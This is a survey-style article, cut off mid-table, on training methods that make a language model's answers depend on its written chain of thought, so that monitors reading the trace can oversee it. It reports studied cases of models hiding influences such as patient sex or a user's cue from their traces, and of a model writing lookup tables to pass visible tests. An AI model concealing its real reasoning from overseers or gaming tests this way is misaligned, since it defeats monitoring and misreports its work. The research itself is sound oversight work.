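# Co-trained Perturbation Generators and Whether They Make a Model Depend on Its Reasoning

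## Corrupted reasoning and what it means for an answer to depend on it

A co-trained perturbation generator is a language model that learns to damage a second model's written reasoning while the second model learns to react to the damage. The aim is to make the second model's answers depend on the reasoning it displays. Language models can write a sensible derivation and then give an answer that doesn't come from it, and people who supervise them by reading the derivation want to rule that out. The training borrows from other adversarial methods in machine learning, in which two networks improve by competing. It also shares their open problem, which is that each network can learn the other's weaknesses and little else.

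### Reasoning traces and the people who read them

Current language models usually write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before answering a hard question. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. Earlier models wrote one when a user prompted them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write one by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone, so training shapes the trace only through its effect on that answer.

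The trace can carry intermediate results that the model needs to reach its answer. Most current models use the transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or a piece of one). A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of steps, each needing the one before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several large AI developers and safety institutes, describes the trace as a form of working memory. The paper distinguishes necessity, where the task is too hard for the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, from propensity, where the model could answer without doing so but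 writes anyway because training gave it that tendency.

This matters to overseers because they can read the text. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour, and models that cheat on a task have often written beforehand that they would. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a monitor limited to actions and final outputs does far worse than one that reads the trace. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that the reasoning helps a monitor only while it stays coupled to what the model does. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same condition central. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. Research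 models can already reason in internal states without text, though nobody has confirmed that any frontier model does.

Some evidence suggests that the coupling between a model's reasoning and its answer is loose. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and found that in 11.8% of cases the models acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the visible answer. The problem may be getting worse, since the post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for its Astra model as reporting that it is less monitorable than earlier models.

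### The corruption test

The most direct check is to break the reasoning and see whether the answer breaks with it. In 2023 Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of this test:

1. The model under test receives a multiple-choice question, writes a trace and answers. The researchers split the trace into sentences.
2. They choose one sentence, and a separate model rewrites it so that it contains a mistake.
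3. They keep the trace up to that point, put the mistaken sentence at the end and throw the rest away. The model under test continues from there.
4. They ask for a final answer and compare it with the original one.

One question in Lanham and colleagues' paper concerns an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The original trace multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%, which is one of the options. The corrupted trace replaces 24% with 20%. Continuing from there, the model calculated 6%, which is not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as the model choosing the closest option available, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The edit therefore changed the answer, but the new answer does not clearly follow from the new reasoning.

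The researchers mainly tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight tasks, using 100 traces per question, each about four sentences long. For each task they plotted how often the answer stayed the same despite a mistake in the trace, by the position of the mistake, and took the area above the curve. A score of 0 would mean that mistakes never changed the answer. The scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, to 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. How much the trace improved accuracy may explain part of this range, but not all of it. Writing a trace raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43% and left it at 96% on ARC Easy, but LogiQA, a logic task, had the second-highest score (0.31) and gained one percentage point from the trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than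 the 175-billion-parameter model did, presumably because the larger model could more often reach the answer without a trace.

These numbers come from one 2023 assistant that wrote traces of a few sentences and had no special training to reason, so they are weak evidence about how current models behave. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs into the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models. In most settings the models still reached the correct answer nearly every time. Their continuations often open with something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and go on to fix the planted error, which a model could hardly do without processing it. The 2023 test would treat these unchanged answers as evidence that the models ignore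 their reasoning. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model ignored the altered reasoning or that it noticed the error and corrected it, an ambiguity that mostly didn't arise with short traces.

### Sensitivity as a distance

It helps to write down what the corruption test measures. Let $q$ be the question, $t$ the trace and $t'$ the edited trace. Given a question and a trace, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer $a$, written $p(a \mid q, t)$. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions, before and after the edit. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

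$$S(t,t') = \sum_a p(a \mid q,t)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid q,t)}{p(a \mid q,t')}$$

This is zero when the edit changes nothing and has no upper limit. It isn't strictly a distance, since swapping $t$ and $t'$ gives a different number. Lanham and colleagues' test is a coarser version that measures only whether the chosen answer changed.

Here is a small example with invented probabilities. A shop has 3 boxes of 6 pens and sells 4 pens; how many are left? The trace reads "3 × 6 = 18, then take away 4" and stops there, so the model has to supply the answer, 14. The edit turns 18 into 16, and anyone who follows the edited trace gets 12. Suppose three models behave identically on the original trace and differently on the edited one:

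| | p(14) | p(12) | p(other) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, original trace | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Model A, edited trace | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Model B, edited trace | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.84 |
| Model C, edited trace | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.84 |

For model B the sum is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.85) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05), or 1.98 − 0.14 + 0. Model C has the same three terms in a different order, so the formula can't distinguish the two models, even though they behaved quite differently. Model B followed the corrupted reasoning to the answer it leads to. Model C moved its probability from 14 to answers that neither version of the trace supports, as a model might if it had only learnt to change its answer when the text looks odd. The formula also can't show whether model A ignored the trace or noticed the error and corrected it.

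Measured sensitivity can also depend on when the answer is taken. Akter and colleagues compute the answer distribution immediately after the edited trace. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue writing first, which gives it a chance to correct the corrupted reasoning. The same model could therefore look very sensitive under one procedure and hardly sensitive under the other.

### Four properties that come apart

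Papers on this subject use "faithful", "robust" and "sensitive" loosely, and a good deal of disagreement comes from that. Four properties need separate names:

- *Sensitivity*: the answer changes when somebody edits the trace, whatever the cause of the change.
- *Genuine dependence*: the answer follows from the content of the trace, including under kinds of edit that the model never met in training.
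- *Recovery*: the model reaches the correct answer although the trace was corrupted.
- *Faithfulness*: the trace truthfully reports how the model reached its answer.

The last definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who insist that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two diverge. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the degree of faithfulness using the information that a model draws from its earlier steps when it writes the next one. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of that information that comes from steps that don't logically support the new step. *A Pragmatic Way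 to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace can tell that the model is doing something dangerous.

A model's answer can change when its trace changes without depending on the reasoning steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models traces whose working was entirely correct but whose last line stated a wrong answer. At around 7 billion parameters, models from several open-weight families followed the last line almost every time. Their answers depended on the stated answer rather than the steps before it, which is no use to anyone who wants the reasoning to matter. This is mainly a weakness of small models. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so about 1% of the time.

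Wording can have a similar effect in larger models. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far without changing its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than under any of their other edits, including those that introduced falsehoods. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. After an early paraphrase, most of the traces examined were about 60% shorter. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing had almost no effect.

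**Dependence without recovery or faithfulness.** Dependence requires sensitivity, since an answer that follows from the content must change when the content changes in a way that matters. But it can easily occur without recovery or faithfulness. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, took problems that a model solved reliably and replaced a stretch of its correct trace with a misleading one. Before any special training, the model almost never recovered. It typically followed the misleading stretch to a wrong answer, much as model B does above. Its answers therefore depended on the trace, at least for edits of this kind, but following misleading text this way is also a serious fault in a model that has to work with unreliable text.

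The gap between dependence and faithfulness is more troubling for oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on difficult prediction tasks, including diagnosing a patient from their measurements and characteristics. They counted a trace as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one, which rules out traces that merely rationalise an answer already computed. They compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a given attribute in the prompt. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses with a necessary trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

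A model can need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out a factor that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues distinguish several levels of reliance on the trace. At a lower level, the model needs the trace for some other job, such as converting units, and the factor then affects the answer in a single pass through the network. At a higher level, the model can't process the factor apart from the trace, and at a still higher one, processing it takes many consecutive steps devoted to it. The researchers found failures at every level except the highest, where they conjecture that monitoring becomes reliable. Their necessity condition is somewhat weaker than genuine dependence, because it shows that the model needs a trace but not that it responds correctly to every change in one. Still, it is hard to see how stronger dependence on the visible steps would by itself make the model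 mention the patient's sex.

Yee, Li and colleagues changed single numbers in correct reasoning traces by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and annotated the continuations by hand (*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, 2024). Sometimes the model pointed out the error and corrected it. At other times it continued with the right number without mentioning the wrong one. In these silent recoveries, the answer stayed the same and did not depend on the altered step, and the text was no longer a valid argument for the answer.

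Open and silent recoveries respond to different things. When the researchers made the planted error larger (off by 101 instead of 1), all three models recovered more often. In GPT-4, open recoveries rose and silent ones fell, while in the other two models most of the increase was in silent recoveries. These models are old, but a training reward for correct answers after corruption still seems to reward both kinds equally.

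Lanham and colleagues remark that reasoning written after the answer is already fixed can still be faithful. In an invented example, the prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, which is wrong. The model writes "I'll go with the professor's choice" and answers B, which is a true report of why it chose B. If we replace that sentence with an argument for option C, the model still answers B, because the hint in the prompt determined the answer both times. The model shows no sensitivity, dependence or recovery, but an overseer reading the original trace would have learnt why it answered B.

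Overseers ultimately want faithfulness, or at least enough of it to catch bad behaviour. A training procedure can target dependence to some extent, because a trainer can edit a trace and observe the result. Faithfulness is harder to target because nobody has independent access to the "true" reasoning to compare the text against. So even a method that always produced genuine dependence would only partly resolve the concern that a trace may be unfaithful.

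### From a test to a game

A developer can train a model on the score that corruption produces. The simplest way is to corrupt traces by a fixed rule, such as swapping plus signs for minus signs, and penalise the model when its answer stays the same. Akter and colleagues warn that a model can avoid the penalty by learning a superficial habit about plus signs. The proposed remedy is to train the source of the corruptions too, which gives a loop with three parts.

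The *generator* is a model that takes a trace and produces an edited one. The *responder* reads the edited trace, answers, and learns from the result. The *validity check* decides whether the edit broke the reasoning. Without it, the generator could be rewarded for edits that only change the wording, or the responder could be penalized for accepting an argument that is still sound. Even in Lanham and colleagues' hand-built test, the mistakes were plausible only "at least 80%" of the time. Akter and colleagues use a verifier that must accept the original trace and reject the edited one. *SPC* (2025) uses a critic that judges single steps as its responder. To check an edit, another model finishes the solution many times from each version of the step, and the pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one.

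Li and colleagues' system runs the loop in its simplest form. Their procedure cuts a correct trace at some point and removes roughly the next tenth of it. The generator writes a misleading replacement, and the responder continues from there to an answer. If the answer is correct, the responder earns 1 and the generator 0; if it is wrong, the rewards are reversed. Both then update before the next round. A single model plays both roles under different prompts. Other systems reward different things, and some don't set the two roles against each other.

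Game theory has terms for what happens over many rounds. A *payoff* is what a player earns from a round, here the 1 or the 0. A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Li and colleagues' rewards add up to 1 each round, so subtracting half a point from each makes the game zero-sum. As a simple example, suppose a generator can either alter a number or drop a condition, and a responder has time to check for only one of these. The responder wins if it checks for the trick in use. Against a generator that always alters numbers, the responder's *best response* is always to check numbers. The generator's best response to that is to drop conditions, then the responder should switch too, and the cycle continues. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose at random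 with even odds, in which case each wins half the time.

Even this toy game shows two ways the training could fall short. The players may chase each other indefinitely, with the responder doing very well against the current generator at every switch but never being ready for the previous one. Or they may reach the equilibrium, where the responder guards against two tricks but would miss a third. A responder that genuinely depended on its reasoning would guard against the third as well. Does paired training produce a responder whose answers follow from its reasoning, or do the generator and the responder just keep exploiting each other's current habits?

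## Training for dependence without a learned generator

Training a generator alongside the responder takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable, so it is justified only if it achieves something that simpler methods don't. Some simpler methods edit reasoning traces by a fixed procedure, while others change the reward or how the model's weights are updated instead. Ordinary training can teach a model to bypass its own reasoning, and all of these methods work against that.

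### Why a model learns to skip a step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied that tendency in small three-layer transformers, trained from scratch to predict the next token in two million short arithmetic chains. Each chain has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, and numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, a clean chain reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 becomes 96.

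The researchers then put errors into the training data. The prompt noise is the probability that they replaced a factor in the problem with a random number, and the reasoning noise is the probability that they replaced the product in the middle step. The final answer was always correct for the original problem. A model can therefore predict the answer from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the problem, which takes two. Suppose the middle step reads 50 − 19 instead of 18 − 19. A model that uses the middle step answers 31, while one that skips it answers 96, which is the answer in the training data.

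With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, the model changed its method during training. It learnt the format, then calculated from the middle step and got about 90% of answers right. It then effectively compared the middle step with the problem. When they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers, and accuracy stayed flat. The middle step was still correct nine times in ten, but the problem was more reliable, so the model finally ignored the middle step and reached about 99%.

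Without noise, both routes predict the answer perfectly, so accuracy can't explain why the model used the middle step. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simpler rules. As they raised the noise in the reasoning, models kept working stepwise up to a threshold, then switched abruptly to the direct route. Models tolerated more noise when the problem had three operations instead of two. When the researchers swapped the order of the problem and the middle step in noise-free data, the model still relied on the simpler expression. The model seems to depend on whatever is easiest to use and predicts well enough, whether or not it is a written reasoning step.

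These models are tiny, and different random seeds changed when the switch happened and even which method the model ended up with. A five-layer model started skipping much sooner. The study didn't cover reinforcement learning, but it suggests a danger in training on corrupted traces. If a trainer corrupts the trace and rewards the original correct answer, the corruption acts like reasoning noise, and ignoring the trace may be the easiest way for the model to improve. The trainer can avoid this by rewarding the answer that the corrupted trace leads to, because the model can then no longer predict the rewarded answer from the question alone.

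### FRODO: learning to follow a different argument

FRODO, a method from 2024, rewards the model in that second way. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, developed it after measuring how much twelve language models used their traces. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that a question has through the trace from the influence it has directly. GPT-4 altered each question, so that "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, and the researchers removed poor alterations by hand. Let $q$ and $t$ be the original question and its trace, $q'$ and $t'$ the altered question and its trace, and $\text{Acc}$ the model's accuracy when given a particular pair. Then

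$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(q,t) - \text{Acc}(q,t'), \qquad \text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(q,t) - \text{Acc}(q',t)$$

A large indirect effect means that the answer changes when the trace changes. The results varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base version of Llama 2 7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. The chat version, which Meta had tuned on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received a counterfactual trace.

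Like the corruption test, the measure is ambiguous when the answer doesn't change. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps in maths problems as wrong and continued with correct ones, which lowered its indirect effect.

FRODO itself consists of two small models. One writes the trace, and the other reads the question and the trace and gives the answer. GPT-3 supplied the training data, which pair each question with a correct trace and with counterfactual traces that argue for a different answer. The writer learns to prefer the correct traces through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The reader minimises a weighted sum of three losses, where $a$ is the correct answer and $a'$ is the answer that the counterfactual trace $t'$ supports:

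$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(a \mid q,t)$$
$$L_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(a' \mid q,t')$$
$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [h(q,t,a) - h(q,t',a)]\big)$$

The language-model loss is the ordinary one for correct answers. The counterfactual loss trains the reader to give the wrong answer when the trace argues for it. In the margin loss, $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer and $m$ is 1, so the correct answer has to score at least one unit higher after the correct trace than after the counterfactual one. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the bracket, which would undo what the accompanying text describes.)

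FRODO gave a T5 model with 3 billion parameters an indirect effect of 39.9 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, compared with 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning on written traces. The improvement was smaller on QuaRel, which asks about qualitative physical relationships, from 29.2 to 31.2. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered the StrategyQA figure the most, to 34.6. FRODO also made models more accurate, but by design it trains the reader to follow a bad argument, so it favors dependence over recovery.

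### FRIT: keeping the steps that matter

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, edit single steps and build preference pairs from the model's own traces:

1. They take a step and look up a loosely related fact in a collection of 350,000 facts, drawn from Wikidata and simple arithmetic. A model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step, and the result replaces that step.
2. The model under training continues from there. If its final answer changes, the original step counts as causally important and stays.
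3. If the answer doesn't change, they delete the original step and everything after it. The model writes a new continuation until it reaches the same answer as before, and the test resumes on the new step.
4. The finished trace, in which every step has passed, becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is the original trace with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact.

Training used DPO in three rounds of 480 questions each. The main measure was the average share of steps that were causally important. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, it rose from 63.2% to 66.6%, with standard errors below one point. The other five combinations of model and dataset gained between about half a point and 1.5 points, which is within or close to the noise. For example, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K rose from 32.9% to 33.6%, and the standard error after training was 5 points.

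Accuracy improved more, from 35.0% to 42.6% for Mistral on GSM8K and from 91.4% to 96.0% for Qwen. Swaroop and colleagues suggest the extra accuracy comes from greater faithfulness. That explanation fits the Qwen result poorly, because accuracy rose by almost five points while measured faithfulness barely changed. Practice on cleaner traces would explain the gain at least as well.

Another problem is that each rejected example contains a fact that doesn't belong. The model can satisfy the training objective by learning to recognise the edit and make such facts less likely, without changing how its answers use the steps.

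Swaroop and colleagues also describe a problem they call *faithfulness drift*, in which the labels go out of date during training because whether a step matters depends on the model's current weights. They therefore rebuild the pairs at the start of each round. This updates the examples as the responder changes, but the editing procedure stays fixed, whereas a co-trained generator would change the procedure too.

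### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A trainer can also avoid editing traces altogether. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace if it helps a reader predict what the model would have answered to a different question. In their main setting, the question includes a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the altered question leaves the cue out. The training has five steps:

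1. Create pairs of questions with and without the cue.
2. Let the model answer both, writing a trace each time.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued question with its trace and answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have the model rewrite each unfaithful trace so that it openly admits the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
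5. Train the model to make the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The weight of each example depends on whether the trace helped the simulator beyond what the answer alone revealed.

In one test question, the user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for someone to eat their husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model described the act as minor in its trace and answered no. After training, it argued in its trace that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

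The researchers score a monitor by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it catches and the share of other answers it correctly clears. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise score well by reporting cue use in every answer. Task accuracy typically changed by one or two points.

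Gains were much smaller, around two points, when a language model wrote more varied alterations, such as changing "most" to "least". On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and the trace helped no more than before.

This method trains faithfulness as the previous section defines it, or at least the part a simulator can check, but it doesn't train dependence. The doughnut answer still came from the user's opinion, and Hase and Potts did not test whether deleting or reversing the admission would change it. The admission is still valuable to an overseer, and none of the methods that edit traces aim to produce it.

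### Controlling what the answer can learn from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the usual reward for a correct result and change only the weight update. The model writes its trace and answer normally. When training then adjusts the weights, one of four interventions weakens the direct route from the prompt to the answer:

- An *update mask* stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is computed.
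- A *gradient mask* leaves attention intact but stops the learning signal from passing along that route.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- *FACT* adds small worst-case disturbances to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the prompt a less dependable source.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learnt arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. All four interventions made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

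The trace could mention the guessed number without affecting the answer, so the researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it at random. With ordinary training, the copy in the prompt became increasingly dominant. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the copy in the trace affected the answer about as much as the copy in the prompt, or more. Training included no such edits, so this is fairly good evidence that the answer depended on the trace, although it concerns a single number in a very small model.

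The next experiment gave Gemma models faulty programs to repair and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learnt to write lookup tables containing the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the trace almost never revealed the lookup table, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three interventions made the trace reveal it much more often, but the model kept using it, the same pattern seen with Counterfactual Simulation Training.

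Jia and colleagues also found that a common way of measuring reliance on a trace, blocking access to it, ranked two models in the wrong order. Other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints it followed in 89.4% of cases, against 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model, yet blocking the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. The researchers mainly rely on gradients instead, which show how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token's representation. They describe these as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

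### Learning the edits instead of the reasoning

Akter and colleagues warned that a responder can learn a fixed set of edits and nothing more, and they then compared random, fixed and learned edits directly. The developers of the methods above differed a good deal in how far they looked for this problem.

The FRIT evaluation hardly addresses it. Its main measure uses the same fact-insertion procedure as the training. On a second measure, which changes a step but leaves the later steps in place, the gains were 0.6 to 1.9 points.

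Paul and colleagues went somewhat further with FRODO. GPT-3 wrote the counterfactual traces used in training and GPT-4 wrote those for the sensitivity test, but both kinds are complete arguments for another answer. The researchers also trained models on two science datasets and tested them on StrategyQA, where FRODO beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.8 and 3.0 points. That test measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the dependence carried over.

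In 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *CASE*, retrained newer models with FRODO and gave them tests that FRODO's training doesn't cover. One replaces the whole trace with dots and records how often the answer changes. On StrategyQA the two kinds of test moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Answer changes with a counterfactual trace, before → after FRODO | Answer changes when dots replace the trace, before → after FRODO |
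|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 99% | 71% → 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% → 96% | 93% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73% → 98% | 73% → 44% |

After FRODO, the models almost always followed a counterfactual argument, but they kept their answer more often when there was no argument. They had probably learnt to follow a certain kind of text when it is present and otherwise answer from the question. Getting better at answering without a trace could explain part of the Llama result, since Llama's accuracy rose by 11 points, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 8. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama's score on the dots test rose from 14% to 48% on the harder ARC science questions. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, FRODO's combined faithfulness score averaged 0.365, compared with 0.366 for the untrained models.

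Wang, Yao and colleagues have a reason to look for weaknesses in FRODO because they propose their own method, but their training shows a similar gap. They fine-tune a model on counterfactual traces, misleading questions and blank questions. On ARC Easy, this training alone raised Llama's score on counterfactual traces from 0.962 to 0.994, but its score on the dots test rose only from 0.042 to 0.078. Blocking attention from the answer to the question at inference raised the dots score to 0.610 without any training. Much of that rise is expected from the design, because a model with access to neither the question nor a real trace has little to base an answer on. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports trade-offs between different aspects of faithfulness and concludes that no single objective covers them all.

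The two methods that don't edit traces give the model no edits to memorise, but they have other limits. Hase and Potts kept six cues out of training, and the monitor scored 81% on them for gpt-oss-120b. A large Qwen model improved from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Training on cues didn't generalise to the more varied alterations, or vice versa.

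Jia and colleagues ran the most demanding transfer test of the four groups. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The CoT Gradient model followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one. When it followed a hint, its trace included the hint around 90% of the time, whereas the ordinary model mentioned hints less often as training went on.

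## A learned editor rewarded for moving the answer

Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) replaces the fixed editing procedure with a small model, the editor, that learns which edits change the responder's answer most. The responder meanwhile learns to change its answer when the editor breaks its trace. The paper behind the method has three versions, each with a different title. The first, *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), swapped one randomly chosen operator per trace and left learned editors to future work. The second, *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, added the editor later the same month. The third, *Causal Consistency Regularization* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), dates from January 2026 and recommends the method mainly for mathematics, formal logic and code,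 where operators are easy to define and check. The differences between the first two versions matter a good deal for how much to believe the paper.

### The training step

For each question, CSR works like this:

1. The responder writes a trace and an answer.
2. The editor reads the question and the trace and changes one or more operators, meaning the symbols or words that determine what a step does. In arithmetic, it might turn a minus sign into a plus sign.
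3. The verifier checks that the edit broke the trace.
4. The responder reads the edited trace and produces a second probability distribution over answers.
5. The loss is the ordinary loss for the correct answer, minus a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the verifier rejected the edit, the divergence doesn't count.

With $a^*$ for the correct answer and $S(t,t')$ for the sensitivity defined in the first section, the loss is

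$$L = -\ln p(a^* \mid q,t) \;-\; \lambda\, v\, S(t,t')$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the edit passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The weight on sensitivity, $\lambda$, is 0.5 in the main experiments. Training lowers $L$, so it pushes the two distributions apart.

The verifier depends on the subject. On ProofWriter, a set of formal deduction problems, a program applies the rules and checks whether the conclusion still follows. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, an edit counts only if it makes the code fail at least one test.

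In the pen-shop example, all three models gave the right answer, 14, the same probability after the original trace, so the first term of the loss is 0.105 for each. Model A, which barely reacted to the edit, gets a total loss of 0.097. Models B and C were equally sensitive to the edit, so both get −0.81. The loss therefore doesn't favor following the edited trace, as B did, over merely abandoning 14, as C did. FRODO avoids this problem by specifying which answer the counterfactual trace supports.

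The divergence also has no upper limit. If model C cut its probability for 14 after the edit from 0.10 to 0.001, its loss would fall to about −2.9, whereas perfect accuracy on the original question could lower the loss by only 0.105. The researchers smooth very small probabilities, which limits the divergence in practice. They also tried two bounded measures, which gave sensitivities of 83.7% and 82.4% on GSM8K, compared with 85.1% for the standard divergence, so the results don't seem to depend on using an unbounded measure.

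Shihab and colleagues write that they needn't store intermediate activations when the responder processes the edited trace. This is puzzling, because a learning signal can travel back through that computation only if the program stores the activations or recomputes them. Without either, training could adjust how the model answers after the original trace but not how it reacts to the edit, which is what the method is meant to train. The claim may just be a mistake in the write-up.

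### What the editor learns

The editor is a six-layer transformer, tiny compared with the main responder, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. It learns through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The editor earns reward for breaking the trace according to the verifier, and more reward the further its edit moves the responder's answer. It loses some reward for longer edits, which discourages it from rewriting the whole trace. The code excerpt in the paper is simpler, with $c$ as the cost per unit of length:

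$$\text{editor's reward} = S(t,t') - c \times \text{edit length}$$

The excerpt has no term for validity. If the training code matches it, training discourages the editor from making harmless edits only if the program withholds the reward when the verifier rejects them.

The editor places 72% of its maths edits in the last 30% of the steps, where random placement would put about 30%. Late edits have an advantage because few correct steps remain afterwards to contradict them. But this pattern could also teach the responder a shortcut, which is to "only pay attention to the last equation". In the first version, the researchers chose edit positions at random to prevent this.

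The editor's tendency to make late edits may come partly from the training set-up. To save computation, the researchers measure divergence only at the last 30% of the operators in a trace. If the editor's reward uses the same restricted measure, it favours late edits.

When the researchers removed the reward for moving the answer, the responder's sensitivity after training fell by 12.2 points on average, about half of the editor's reported advantage over random swaps. The other half presumably comes from choosing edits that are valid and plausible.

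Whether CSR is a game in the sense of the first section depends on whether the editor learns alongside the responder. An editor trained beforehand would be a fixed procedure, though a more elaborate one than swapping signs. The paper gives no schedule for updating the two models, but the editor's reward depends on the responder's answers, so the responder has to take part while the editor learns. The code excerpt also detaches the editor's loss from the computation that produced the divergence. This precaution makes most sense if the same computation also updates the responder, which suggests that the two models train together, though it doesn't show how often each one updates. Even then, they would not be opponents in the usual sense, because both gain when the answer moves.

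### The reported gains

The main measure is counterfactual outcome sensitivity. Among the questions that a model answers correctly, it is the share on which the answer changes after an edit to the trace. The second version compares ordinary fine-tuning with CSR using random swaps and CSR using the learned editor:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR, random swaps | CSR, learned editor |
|---|---|---|---|
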